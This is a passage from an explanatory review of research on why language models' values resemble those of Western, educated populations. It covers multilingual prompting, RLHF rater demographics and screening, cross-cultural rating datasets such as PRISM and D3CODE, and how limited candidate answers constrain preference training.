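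Arabic models look more distinctive, at least when people judge their writing. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated answers to culturally sensitive prompts. Google's Gemini 3.1 and the Arabic-centric Fanar 2.0 received nearly the same average rating (3.84 and 3.83), but the raters marked them down for almost entirely different reasons. They faulted general-purpose models for a secular tone or for presenting "both sides" of matters the raters considered settled, and Arabic-centric models for errors about scripture. The secular tone resembles the survey results, and the Arabic-centric models mostly avoided it.

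Arabic text may not be the cause, though, because developers of such models also tune them toward Arab norms. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) notes that the makers of Fanar, ALLaM and AceGPT (which was left off the cultural map because of its refusals) advertise them as better aligned with Arab culture. It objects that this treats many regional cultures as one.

The chief difficulty with the Chinese models is that their training text was not very different from that of American models. Qwen 3 learned from perhaps three times as much English as Chinese. The developers may also have trained on American models' output. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing so, and DeepSeek's model has reportedly identified itself as GPT-4. Some copying could happen by accident, because Common Crawl now includes AI-written pages, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) documents. Haslett and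 colleagues say that copying would explain how the skew spreads but not how the first models acquired it.

Copying also makes it harder to use Chinese models to study raters' influence. A model trained on GPT-4's answers indirectly learns what OpenAI's raters liked, so it could sound American even if its developer relied on Chinese raters. That result would therefore be weaker evidence against the raters' nationality as the main cause. For a similar reason, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) cautions that a developer's location is not evidence that its model represents the values of people there.

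### The same model in another language

Asking one model the same question in several languages avoids some of these problems, because the training and tuning stay the same. If text in each language reflected its speakers' values, and prompting in that language brought those values out, the model's answers in Chinese should resemble Chinese people's answers. Durmus and colleagues tried translated prompts, as did Wedgwood and colleagues, and both groups found little such effect.

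Other studies find small shifts. In the experiment by Haslett and colleagues, matching the survey's language to the respondents' raised similarity by 0.04 on the values questions and 0.02 on the moral questionnaire. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored models on Hofstede's dimensions in English and Chinese and found no significant difference for most models and dimensions. GPT and DeepSeek changed the most, on two dimensions each. Luther and Brown report a larger effect. Switching from English to Chinese cut the distance from China by 15% across their six models, while keeping the question in English and telling the model to answer as a Chinese person cut it by 30%.

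The shifts don't always go in the expected direction. Jeripity Venkata compared advice given in a user's own language with advice given in English to a user who named the same country. Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language, by 0.14 on the five-point scale, whereas Gemini's moved toward individualism. Naming the country had a large effect for all three models in that study. In *One Model, Many Morals*, moral judgments changed with the language, but the changes were only sparsely and inconsistently related to native speakers' values. *Tears or Cheers?* (2026) asked two models to predict emotional reactions in different cultures and found that English prompts worked best, even for material in other languages.

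The training text could still be the source of a model's values even if the language of the prompt has little effect on them. A model could absorb its values mainly from English text and then express them in every language it knows. Preference training could also spread a single set of values across languages, so these experiments cannot separate the two causes. They are evidence against the simpler idea that a prompt in Chinese makes a model draw on the views of Chinese writers.

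*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that models' responses expressed mainly secular and self-expressive values in every language tested except Hindi, in which some models switched to traditional and survival values. This could be because the Hindi training text expresses those values more often, or because the models are worse at Hindi.

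## Who the raters are and how they are chosen and instructed

A company can't survey everyone who writes on the web, but it can survey its raters, and a few early developers surveyed theirs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports OpenAI's survey. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the people who rated Anthropic's early assistants. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the volunteers who built a free public dataset.

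| | InstructGPT | Anthropic | OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of pool | About 40 contractors | About 30 "select" workers, plus a larger general group | Over 13,500 volunteers |
| Survey answers | 19 | 28 select, 115 general | 270 |
| Male | 50% | 54% select, 47% general | 89% |
| Age | 74% under 35 | Under 35: 46% select, 25% general | Median 26 |
| College degree | 89% | 71% select, 64% general | Varied |

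### The documented pools

OpenAI hired its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Fewer than half of them took part in the survey. Its published nationality percentages (22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American) fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The survey was anonymous, so it cannot show how many ratings each respondent supplied. The contractors also wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, so they influenced the model at two stages.

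Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used American raters. They recruited experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and freelancers on Upwork. They briefly tried international Mechanical Turk workers, and spot-checks suggested that the data were considerably worse, though they did not study this systematically. They judged quality mainly by how sophisticated and varied a worker's own messages to the model were, which puts anyone writing in a second language at a disadvantage. The raters were also a narrow sample of Americans. Of the 115 general workers who answered a demographic survey, 82% were white and only one was Hispanic.

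Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of Anthropic's data. In the company's data on attempts to provoke harmful answers, about 50 of 324 US workers made about 80% of the attempts, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). This concentration affects how the sampling argument applies, because a group's share of a preference dataset is its share of the comparisons, not of the people. When 20 raters make most of the comparisons, the habits of two or three of them can affect the data as much as the nationality of the rest.

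OpenAssistant accepted volunteers from anywhere, and its data cover 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large share of English to the project's origins among English-speaking open-source programmers, and that of Spanish to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning. They recruited survey respondents through the project's Discord server, so the survey results best describe its more active members. A few very active users again supplied much of the data. Unlike most raters, these volunteers also wrote nearly all the answers they ranked, so they were not limited to choosing between a model's suggestions.

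Other published pools are more uniformly Western. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that the raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were white. Google's researchers acknowledge in *LaMDA* (2022) that the crowdworkers for their chatbot, including a US pool that judged safety, may not reflect its users. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) used a much larger sample of 23,404 people to compare 28 models, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics, but everyone was in the United Kingdom or the United States.

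### What developers disclose now

The detailed accounts of training data above are from 2022 and 2023, and developers have since replaced the commercial models they describe. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 developers on their disclosure of 100 items of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, though part of the drop may be because the team rewrote the items. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about.

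One item covers where the workers behind a developer's main sources of human-made data are located, along with their pay and protections. Another covers the instructions they received. No item covers their education or how the developer screened them, so a developer could get a full score without disclosing either, though both are among the most important facts for sampling.

The previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), had already listed data labor among the areas in which most or all developers remained opaque. However, several companies reported that year that they used no human labor to create training data, in which case they had no raters to describe.

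Independent researchers can't easily get information about raters. Smart and colleagues note that reliable figures on annotators are scarce because companies often treat them as proprietary. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that public datasets often lack reliable rater IDs, without which nobody can tell whether 20 people or 2,000 made the choices. Outsiders therefore probably know more about InstructGPT's 40 contractors than about the raters of most models released since.

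### Asian raters, Western answers

Of the 18 InstructGPT labelers whose nationality is known, four came from the United States or Canada and eight from the Philippines or Bangladesh. Yet GPT-3.5 and later OpenAI models gave survey answers closest to those of mainly WEIRD countries. If raters simply passed on the typical values of their countries, a pool like InstructGPT's should have made the models' answers closer to those of other countries.

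GPT-3.5 and its successors may have had different raters, so the match between raters and models is imperfect. The instruction-tuned GPT-3 that Tao and colleagues tested is probably a closer match. It scored high on self-expression but was not especially secular, so the puzzle is clearer for self-expression than for secularism.

The raters for Anthropic's model were mainly North American, and its answers also leaned Western in the tests by Durmus and colleagues. Two companies with apparently very different rater pools thus produced models with a similar lean. The comparison is rough because the models differed in many other ways, but the similarity is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's answers simply reflect its raters' nationality.

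### Screening for agreement

One possible explanation is that OpenAI selected labelers who already thought like its researchers. Candidates flagged toxic, sexual, political or otherwise sensitive passages, ranked model answers by quality, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers did the same flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, though they applied this cutoff loosely. In an earlier project on summarizing text, researchers had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

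Such a test can change the makeup of a pool even if no one considers nationality. Suppose that 30 of 100 applicants share the researchers' tastes and agree with them on 80% of comparisons, while the other 70 agree on 65%. If the test has 50 comparisons and a pass mark of 75%, each of the 30 has about an 81% chance of passing, and each of the 70 has about a 7% chance. About 24 people from the first group and five from the second will pass. People who share the researchers' tastes were 30% of the applicants but are about 84% of the pool, yet a survey might still show that most of the raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

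OpenAI also screened partly for variety. It could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech for, and used the answers to assemble a team that covered many of them.

The InstructGPT paper includes a partial check on the effect of screening. OpenAI hired additional labelers from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These unscreened labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the screened labelers did. The screened labelers agreed with one another less often (73% of comparisons) than the unscreened labelers did (77%).

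These results suggest that screening did little to change ordinary judgments of quality. They are weaker evidence about values, because GPT-3 often failed to do what the user had asked, and people from any country could see that. The comparison is more like the prompt about mending a bicycle tire than the one about the job offer. OpenAI's researchers called for more work on cases where people disagree.

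Anthropic did not select workers for agreement with its researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. A model can evidently look Western without this kind of screening, which is unsurprising when the raters are American.

### Written guidelines

Guidelines can bring raters' choices closer to a company's preferences even without screening. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to work out what the user wanted and judge the answers by that. Most of the prompts for the reward model came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees, and about 96% of the whole dataset was in English. A labeler in Manila might therefore have been guessing what someone in San Francisco would find useful, and a good guess would reveal little about the labeler's own values.

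Some of the written rules also touched on values. Answers were supposed to treat people with kindness and respect and not denigrate particular groups. This overlaps with the tolerance that places a country high on self-expression, but a labeler who disapproved of homosexuality could still have followed the rule and marked down an answer that insulted gay people. Other rules countered American assumptions, such as the assumption that "football" means American football.

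These rules come from the instructions for the final evaluation, when labelers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI told them to prioritize helpfulness when they rated the training data, so the published wording may overstate how much a concern for respect influenced the model.

Some evidence suggests that guidelines affect the finished model. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. For example, when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could predict the result accurately. OpenAI's researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Kilcher and colleagues asked their volunteers for polite, concise and friendly answers, and reported that models trained on the data followed the guidelines closely.

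Both examples are more about manners than moral values. To measure how guidelines affect a model's values, researchers would need to give similar groups of raters different guidelines and train a model on each group's ratings. OpenAI's team listed the effect of different instructions among the questions needing more study.

Bai and colleagues gave their raters more freedom and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. But they did tell the raters that lying isn't helpful, and that the assistant should be polite and never condone obviously bad or illegal behavior.

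Smart and colleagues argue that annotators rarely get to question the categories they apply, because whoever pays for the work decides what the labels mean. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their workers chat rooms where they could raise questions. But the companies' researchers also used the chat rooms to advise on difficult cases, which gave them another way to influence the ratings.

### Educated people who work in English

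The labelers may also have differed from most of their compatriots before OpenAI tested or instructed them. Seventeen of the 19 who answered the survey had a degree, and 14 were under 35. They had found freelance work online, and nearly all the material they rated was in English. Samples that psychologists recruit abroad have the same problem. Deliberately seeking diversity may not solve it, since the participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) all spoke English and were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

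This explanation is plausible, especially since Wightman and colleagues found that models agree more with educated Europeans than with less educated ones. However, the evidence for InstructGPT's labelers is indirect, because OpenAI's published survey results cover their backgrounds and how they felt about the job, but not their values. If the labelers had also answered the ten questions behind the cultural map, we could see whether the Bangladeshi ones were closer to Bangladesh or to Sweden, though four people would give only a rough idea.

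### Few questions about values

The labelers may have held views typical of their countries but had little opportunity to express them. This explanation has the most direct support, because OpenAI published figures on what they rated. Only 1.1% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for a moral judgment, and 7.7% asked for opinionated content. The most common request, at 46%, was to write something, such as a story or an advertisement.

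If the 1.1% applies to all 33,207 training prompts, about 365 of them asked for a moral judgment, or roughly nine per labeler. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, so moral questions supplied between 2,200 and 13,000 pairs. Usually only one labeler rated a given comparison, so the "Filipino view" on any particular moral question would have been one person's view. Values also come up in stories and advice, so these figures understate how many chances labelers had to express theirs, but perhaps not by enough to matter.

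OpenAI built the reward model from a version of GPT-3, so on subjects that labelers rarely rated, it had to rely more on what it had learned from text. OpenAI also mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage of tuning, with eight text examples for every practice response, so that InstructGPT would not score worse on standard language tests. Both choices favored the leanings of the people who wrote the text over those of the raters.

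The penalty for drifting from the starting model was too weak to explain the raters' limited influence. OpenAI set it at 0.02, which corresponds to a reward weight of 50. In the invented job offer example, a weight of 5 was enough for a representative pool to overturn the base model's preference. With a weight of 50, training could have considerably changed the model's answers about marriage or religion if the labelers had rated enough of those answers and disagreed with what GPT-3 tended to write.

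## How much ratings differ between societies

The error formula multiplies the imbalance in a rater pool by the gap between the groups' preference rates. If Filipino and American raters would have picked the same answers, it didn't matter which of them OpenAI hired. Developers rarely publish ratings by country, so most evidence about the gap comes from researchers who recruited raters in many countries and recorded who they were.

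### PRISM: 1,500 people and 21 models

The most detailed study of chatbot preferences is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, the study recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. They first answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a chatbot. Then 1,396 of them held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

The researchers asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", then continued with the model they had rated highest. The researchers recorded each slider position as a score from 1 to 100. They gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so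 the scores should reflect the participants' own tastes.

The team ranked the models by how often each one outscored the others, then repeated the ranking for people from each part of the world. Compared with their overall ranks, Meta's Llama 7B fell seven places among participants born in Asia, Mistral 7B rose seven places among those born in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans.

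These shifts are based on few people. Only 60 participants were born in Asia and 118 in Africa, 91 of whom came from South Africa. The PRISM team also drew random samples of 100 people from the whole dataset and found so much noise that the top ten models were nearly tied. When models are that close, a small change in scores can move one several places, so a seven-place fall in a group of 60 could easily be due to chance.

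People also chose their own topics, which makes the regional rankings harder to interpret. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region, so a model could rank lower in the United States because it answers questions about abortion badly, not because Americans have different tastes. The team found clusters of nearly identical questions from very different people. Fourteen participants, half of them religious, asked some version of "Does God exist?" People scored the answers differently even within these clusters, but the clusters are too small to compare countries.

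The team also simulated what happens when a few people choose one model for everybody. They drew a small group from the US sample, gave everyone the model this group rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited the rest of the population. They did this many times with representative groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people, and with groups of 100 who were all male, all white or all aged 45 and over. They repeated this with the British sample.

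Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. A group of 100 American men tended to choose worse for the population than a representative group of the same size. All-white groups tended to choose slightly better for the US population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off, which an average over the whole population would have hidden. Because the team ran the simulation only in the United States and the United Kingdom, it shows how an unrepresentative pool can hurt people outside it, but does not measure how badly Americans would choose for Indians.

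Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being rated highest by an American participant who saw it alongside three others picked at random. Random choice would give 25%, so participants did share some tastes. But because they all lived in one country, the figure mostly reflects disagreement among individuals.

PRISM recruited from more countries than the commercial pools whose makeup is known, but its sample is still skewed. About 42% of participants were born in the United States or the United Kingdom, 65% were white, 59% had a university degree, and only 31 people described themselves as Muslim. Nobody in the sample lived in India or China. Participants had to be fluent in English, and nearly all the conversations were in English. If people with less schooling or no English differ more from Americans than these participants did, the dataset understates the gap between societies.

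### Offensive comments in eight regions

Studies of offensive language have larger samples from outside the West. Raters make a similar judgment when they mark down harmful chatbot answers, although choosing between two answers is a different task. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, with more than 500 in each of eight regions. Each person scored 40 English-language comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The full set contained 4,554 comments, many chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them.

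Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt gave significantly different scores from raters elsewhere. Part of the difference may be general strictness, which matters less for preference data because someone who finds everything a little more offensive will still pick the same answer out of two.

A better guide is how often people agreed about which comments were worse. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters scored between 0.09 and 0.14 with others from their own region and between 0.09 and 0.11 with those from other regions. North Americans, for example, scored 0.14 among themselves and 0.11 with everyone else. The difference was statistically reliable for North America, Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa, but it was much smaller than the disagreement within each region. Grouping raters by their moral views instead of by region produced a wider range of scores, from 0.07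 in one group to 0.18 in another.

Davani and colleagues also list three comments that most raters found offensive in four regions but not in the other four. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students and blamed feminism. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while most in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian region and the Chinese region did not. The majorities in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did not all agree on any of the three comments.

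Chance may explain such splits. A comment needed only three raters per region, and a majority of three people is a poor estimate of what people in a region think. If people everywhere were evenly divided about a comment, each region's majority would be random, and the probability of eight regions splitting four against four would be 70/256, or 27%. Hundreds of the more than 4,500 contentious comments could split the regions evenly without any real difference between regions.

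### Who agrees with the original labels

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries, all visitors to a research website, instead of paid workers. The volunteers rated 300 short descriptions of behavior, such as "telling a woman what to do", from a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 statements from a dataset of hate speech. The original raters were mostly American for the first dataset and mostly British for the second. The team calculated how closely the average ratings from each group of volunteers tracked the original labels.

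The table groups the raters by where they had lived longest. A correlation of 1 would mean that a group's ratings rose and fell exactly with the original labels. The number of ratings is in brackets.

| Region | Social acceptability | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 0.76 (8,289) | 0.70 (4,025) |
| Confucian | 0.75 (528) | 0.47 (154) |
| Baltic | 0.73 (140) | 0.38 (54) |
| Protestant Europe | 0.65 (706) | 0.40 (387) |
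| Catholic Europe | 0.64 (452) | 0.32 (183) |
| West and South Asia | 0.63 (413) | 0.34 (116) |
| Orthodox Europe | 0.56 (426) | 0.36 (139) |
| African-Islamic | 0.54 (316) | 0.39 (234) |
| Latin America | 0.45 (281) | 0.39 (65) |

Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets agree best with people like those who labeled them, but the groups they compared supplied very different numbers of ratings. English speakers supplied about 28 ratings for each description of behavior, while most other groups supplied one or two. An average of 28 ratings is much less noisy than a single rating, so it would correlate better with a dataset's labels even if every group's underlying agreement with those labels were the same.

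The standard formula for this effect gives a rough idea of its size. If a group shared the English speakers' views exactly but supplied only one rating per item, its correlation would be about 0.55 for acceptability and 0.47 for hate speech, given how well English speakers agreed with one another. Only Latin America falls clearly below that level on acceptability, but every group except the Confucian one does on hate speech, so there is probably a real difference in how groups rate hate speech.

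That difference does not follow the line between WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Raters from Protestant Europe, which includes some of the WEIRDest countries, were about as close to the hate speech labels (0.40) as raters from African-Islamic countries (0.39). Language may explain more, since native English speakers reached 0.70 and everyone else 0.46. A Dutch volunteer may miss an insult that a British one recognizes.

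### Safety ratings in the United States and India

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the obvious dataset for chatbot safety, a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. In one part, 173 people in the United States and India rated 990 conversations. In the other, 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations, and the team later excluded 19 of these raters for careless work. The paper concentrates on the American part and gives no figure for how far Indian and American ratings diverged.

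In the American part, in-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts considered the conversation unsafe and the majority did not. These experts also write the guidelines for raters, so the disagreement probably has more to do with company policy than with culture. Still, choosing between experts and ordinary raters can change a third of the labels, which is more than anyone has shown for choosing between countries.

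Aroyo and colleagues also compared how much American raters agreed within each ethnic group. Latino raters agreed most by one measure, and white raters by two others.

### Individual habits and demographic groups

The strongest evidence that demographics matter little comes from *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025). The study combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The safety ratings came from the American part of DICES. The researchers trained a language model, with the same kind of scoring component that reward models use, to predict which rating a particular person gave a particular text. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number that identified the rater, or both.

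When the model had been given other ratings by the same people, demographic details improved its predictions a little. Each person's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID made no real difference. The team then tested the model on people whose ratings it had not been given, for whom an ID number is useless. Demographics should still help here if people of the same age, gender, race and education rate alike, but they hardly improved the predictions.

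Orlikowski and colleagues explain the discrepancy by noting that the gains from demographics were concentrated among raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, such as the only Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree. These descriptions identified individuals, so the model could learn each person's rating habits. The gains were small for raters who shared a common profile, such as white women in their fifties with a college degree, because the model had learned almost nothing about groups.

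This is a strong reason not to assume that a person's category predicts their ratings. It is weaker evidence about countries, because all the raters were in the United States and the team did not test nationality.

Another study that found stable ratings has a similar limitation. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 2,300 everyday dilemmas based on personality questionnaires. In one, a manager who fears layoffs asks whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Each dilemma had two options, one that expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness and one that went against it. For each dilemma, ten people from a pool of 550 chose the option they thought was better.

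Americans and English people chose the empathetic option equally often, 42% of the time. They differed most on emotion regulation, where Americans chose it 46% of the time and English people 50%. Age made slightly more difference. People under 35 chose the empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% of those aged 45 to 54.

But Americans and English people, who are culturally close, supplied 93% of the ratings. The percentages are also averages over hundreds of dilemmas, which can hide disagreement about each one. If 80% of one group and 20% of another chose empathy in the first dilemma, and the proportions were reversed in the second, both groups would average 50%. Taubenfeld and colleagues show that the groups were about equally inclined toward empathy overall, but not that they wanted it in the same situations.

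### How a small share of the variance can reverse a majority

In several of these results, people differ a great deal, but the group they belong to accounts for little of the difference. The choice of group may still matter for preference data.

The formula for cultural distance also gives the share of variance that a group explains. For two groups of equal size and a choice between A and B, (T − W) / T is the proportion of all the variation in choices that lies between the groups. If the two groups together are evenly divided, it reduces to the square of the gap between them:

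share of variance = (p1 − p2)².

Squaring makes small gaps look negligible. The first three rows of the table follow this formula, and the last two use the full one.

| Group 1 prefers A | Group 2 prefers A | Variance explained | Majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 48% | 0.2% | Opposite |
| 55% | 45% | 1% | Opposite |
| 60% | 40% | 4% | Opposite |
| 70% | 20% | 25% | Opposite |
| 95% | 75% | 8% | Same |

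The share of variance explained by group membership measures how well someone could guess an individual's choice from their group, not which answer each group prefers. In the second row, group membership explains 1% of the variance, yet the groups prefer different answers. In the last row, it explains eight times as much, and both groups prefer A.

This is why a study like Orlikowski and colleagues' could miss a difference that matters for training. In the second row, a guess at a person's choice made without knowing their group is right half the time. Knowing the group raises that to 55%, an improvement that would be easy to overlook among the much larger differences between individuals.

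Averaging over a large pool cancels out most individual differences, but not a difference between groups. In a random sample of 1,000 people from group 1, a majority will almost always prefer A, while in a sample of the same size from group 2, a majority will almost always prefer B. The reward gap is then about +0.20 for group 1 and −0.20 for group 2. If the base model favors neither answer and the reward weight is 10, the tuned model chooses A 88% of the time when trained on group 1's ratings and 12% of the time when trained on group 2's.

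Chance matters more in small pools. If only 20 people from group 1 rate the two answers, a majority will prefer B about a quarter of the time. When a few people supply most of the ratings, as in Anthropic's early data, chance can affect the result more than a modest difference between countries does.

When country explains only a small share of the variance in ratings, countries may still have opposite majorities on many prompts, or they may not differ meaningfully at all. To tell which, researchers have to compare countries' average choices on each kind of prompt.

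### Which prompts divide people

Participants in the PRISM survey broadly agreed that it was important for a chatbot to be factual, well written and helpful. The average importance ratings for these qualities were between 86 and 89 out of 100, and most people's ratings were close to the averages. Participants disagreed more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and widely spread answers.

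The models' rankings also depended on the subject. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where people could ask about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. Style and caution may explain some of this, because participants gave lower scores to answers that refused to engage.

*D3CODE* has the clearest comparison between regions. Davani and colleagues sorted its comments into three kinds and measured how much the majority rating varied across eight regions for each kind. Comments that mentioned a religion, a gender identity or a sexual orientation had the widest spread, at 0.47. Comments from a general sample had a spread of 0.41, but the team had picked them for being contentious, so the gap between ordinary comments and those mentioning religion or identity is probably larger. Comments with moral language had the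 narrowest spread, at 0.31.

Because each regional majority can rest on three people, some of that spread is individual disagreement that looks regional. The order still suggests that regions don't disagree much over moral content alone, and that they disagree more when a text is about particular kinds of people. Research within the United States fits this. Orlikowski and colleagues note that a rater's background seems to matter most when the text concerns the rater's own group, as when gay people rate homophobic comments.

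The largest gaps between societies are therefore likely to be on prompts about religion, sexuality and gender, which are also the subjects that separate countries most on the World Values Survey. Gaps are small on everyday dilemmas about tact or self-control, but this comparison covers only Americans and English people. Gaps are plausibly small for practical requests, such as how to mend a bicycle tire, because people in different societies share a wish for accurate and helpful answers. However, none of these studies tested this directly by having people in different countries compare the same repair instructions.

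Measuring how much two countries differ on a single prompt takes many raters from each. The US-Indian part of DICES has 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. If half came from each country, the gap on any one conversation would have to be about 25 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A gap of 10 points, enough to reverse a majority, would usually go undetected. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed about 15,000 people in five countries, so its national samples are far larger.

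## How ratings change a model's values

Most people in one country may prefer the opposite answer to most people in another, but a model can learn this difference only if raters compare those answers and training on their choices changes how the model behaves. Either step can fail, no matter who the raters are.

### What raters can choose from

The survey in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows how often the first step fails. YouGov, a polling company, recruited nationally representative samples totaling about 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, most of them at Meta, put together 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. About 70% of the prompts dealt with the two axes of the cultural map. For each prompt, the researchers prepared two answers that expressed opposite values and a third that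 balanced them. Each participant picked a favorite for 20 of the prompts, choosing among these three answers and the default response of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The team placed people on the map by scoring a secular choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5 and a traditional one as 0, and did the same for self-expression and survival. They left out choices of the Llama answer and averaged the rest. In all five countries, people clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell in each quadrant. Some of this variety must be noise, because participants saw only about seven prompts per axis. If people chose at random among the three prepared answers, about a quarter would still score below 0.3 or above 0.7 on an axis.

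The team then gave the same prompts to 21 models, which answered in their own words. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more or less secular, or more or less self-expressive, than the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quadrant. Only 41% of people, scored by their average choices, were at least as high on both axes as the lowest model scores. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models. This does not mean that people would reject 59% of the models' answers.

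This matters for training because developers usually get candidate responses by sampling several answers to the same prompt. On average, only 15% of sets of four included a traditional answer, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Elsewhere, the paper gives the share of sets without such an answer as 60 to 80%. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15% of sets would correspond to about 4% of answers, because 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. A dataset of paired answers would then include a traditional one in only about 8% of its comparisons. Sampling more randomly from the models did not reliably help. If every candidate reply to a grieving user offers secular comfort, the dataset will record a preference for secular comfort even from religious raters.

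The researchers tested how much this limits training. They took the opening prompts from the PRISM dataset and had GPT-4o, instead of people, choose the answer that best expressed one particular value, such as traditional values. Each resulting dataset resembled ratings from people who all wanted the same thing, a more extreme change than any recruitment drive could achieve. They then adapted two Llama models with four methods. One method only put ten examples in the prompt. The others were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO.

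All four methods largely failed with ordinary candidate answers. GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned models with the originals and judged the tuned answers closer to the desired value only about half the time, no better than chance. This held even for PRISM's own candidates, which came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". With these candidates, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons.

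GPT-4o labeled the data and graded the results, so the tuned models may partly have learned its quirks. But it did so for every set of candidates, so its quirks are unlikely to explain the difference in results between sets. The experiment shows that even a unanimous rater pool can have almost no influence on a model's values if the candidates are too alike. It did not test how much a realistic mixture of raters would change a model when the candidates differ.

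The models could write traditional answers when asked for variety, so they did not lack the knowledge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that reinforcement learning cannot reinforce an attempt that a model never makes. It can reinforce a rare answer, though. A model that gives the traditional answer 4% of the time starts with odds of 1 to 24. If 60% of raters preferred that answer, then under the formula for tuned odds, a reward weight of 10 would raise its chance to about 70%. Training can discover this preference only if raters see the answer, so the missing comparisons may be a bigger obstacle than the low starting odds.

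The team used the same approach to collect a public dataset, Community Alignment, from paid annotators in the same five countries. For the first message of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default Llama answer. The table compares Community Alignment with Anthropic's early public dataset and PRISM.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
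| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

With ten or more raters on one prompt, researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers, which PRISM rarely allowed. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education, which the team did balance in the survey. None of the five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

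### Example answers come before ratings

Raters usually judge answers from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the example answers used in that stage can determine the model's values before anyone compares two responses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much each stage of training changes a model's values. They started with four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies throughout training. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

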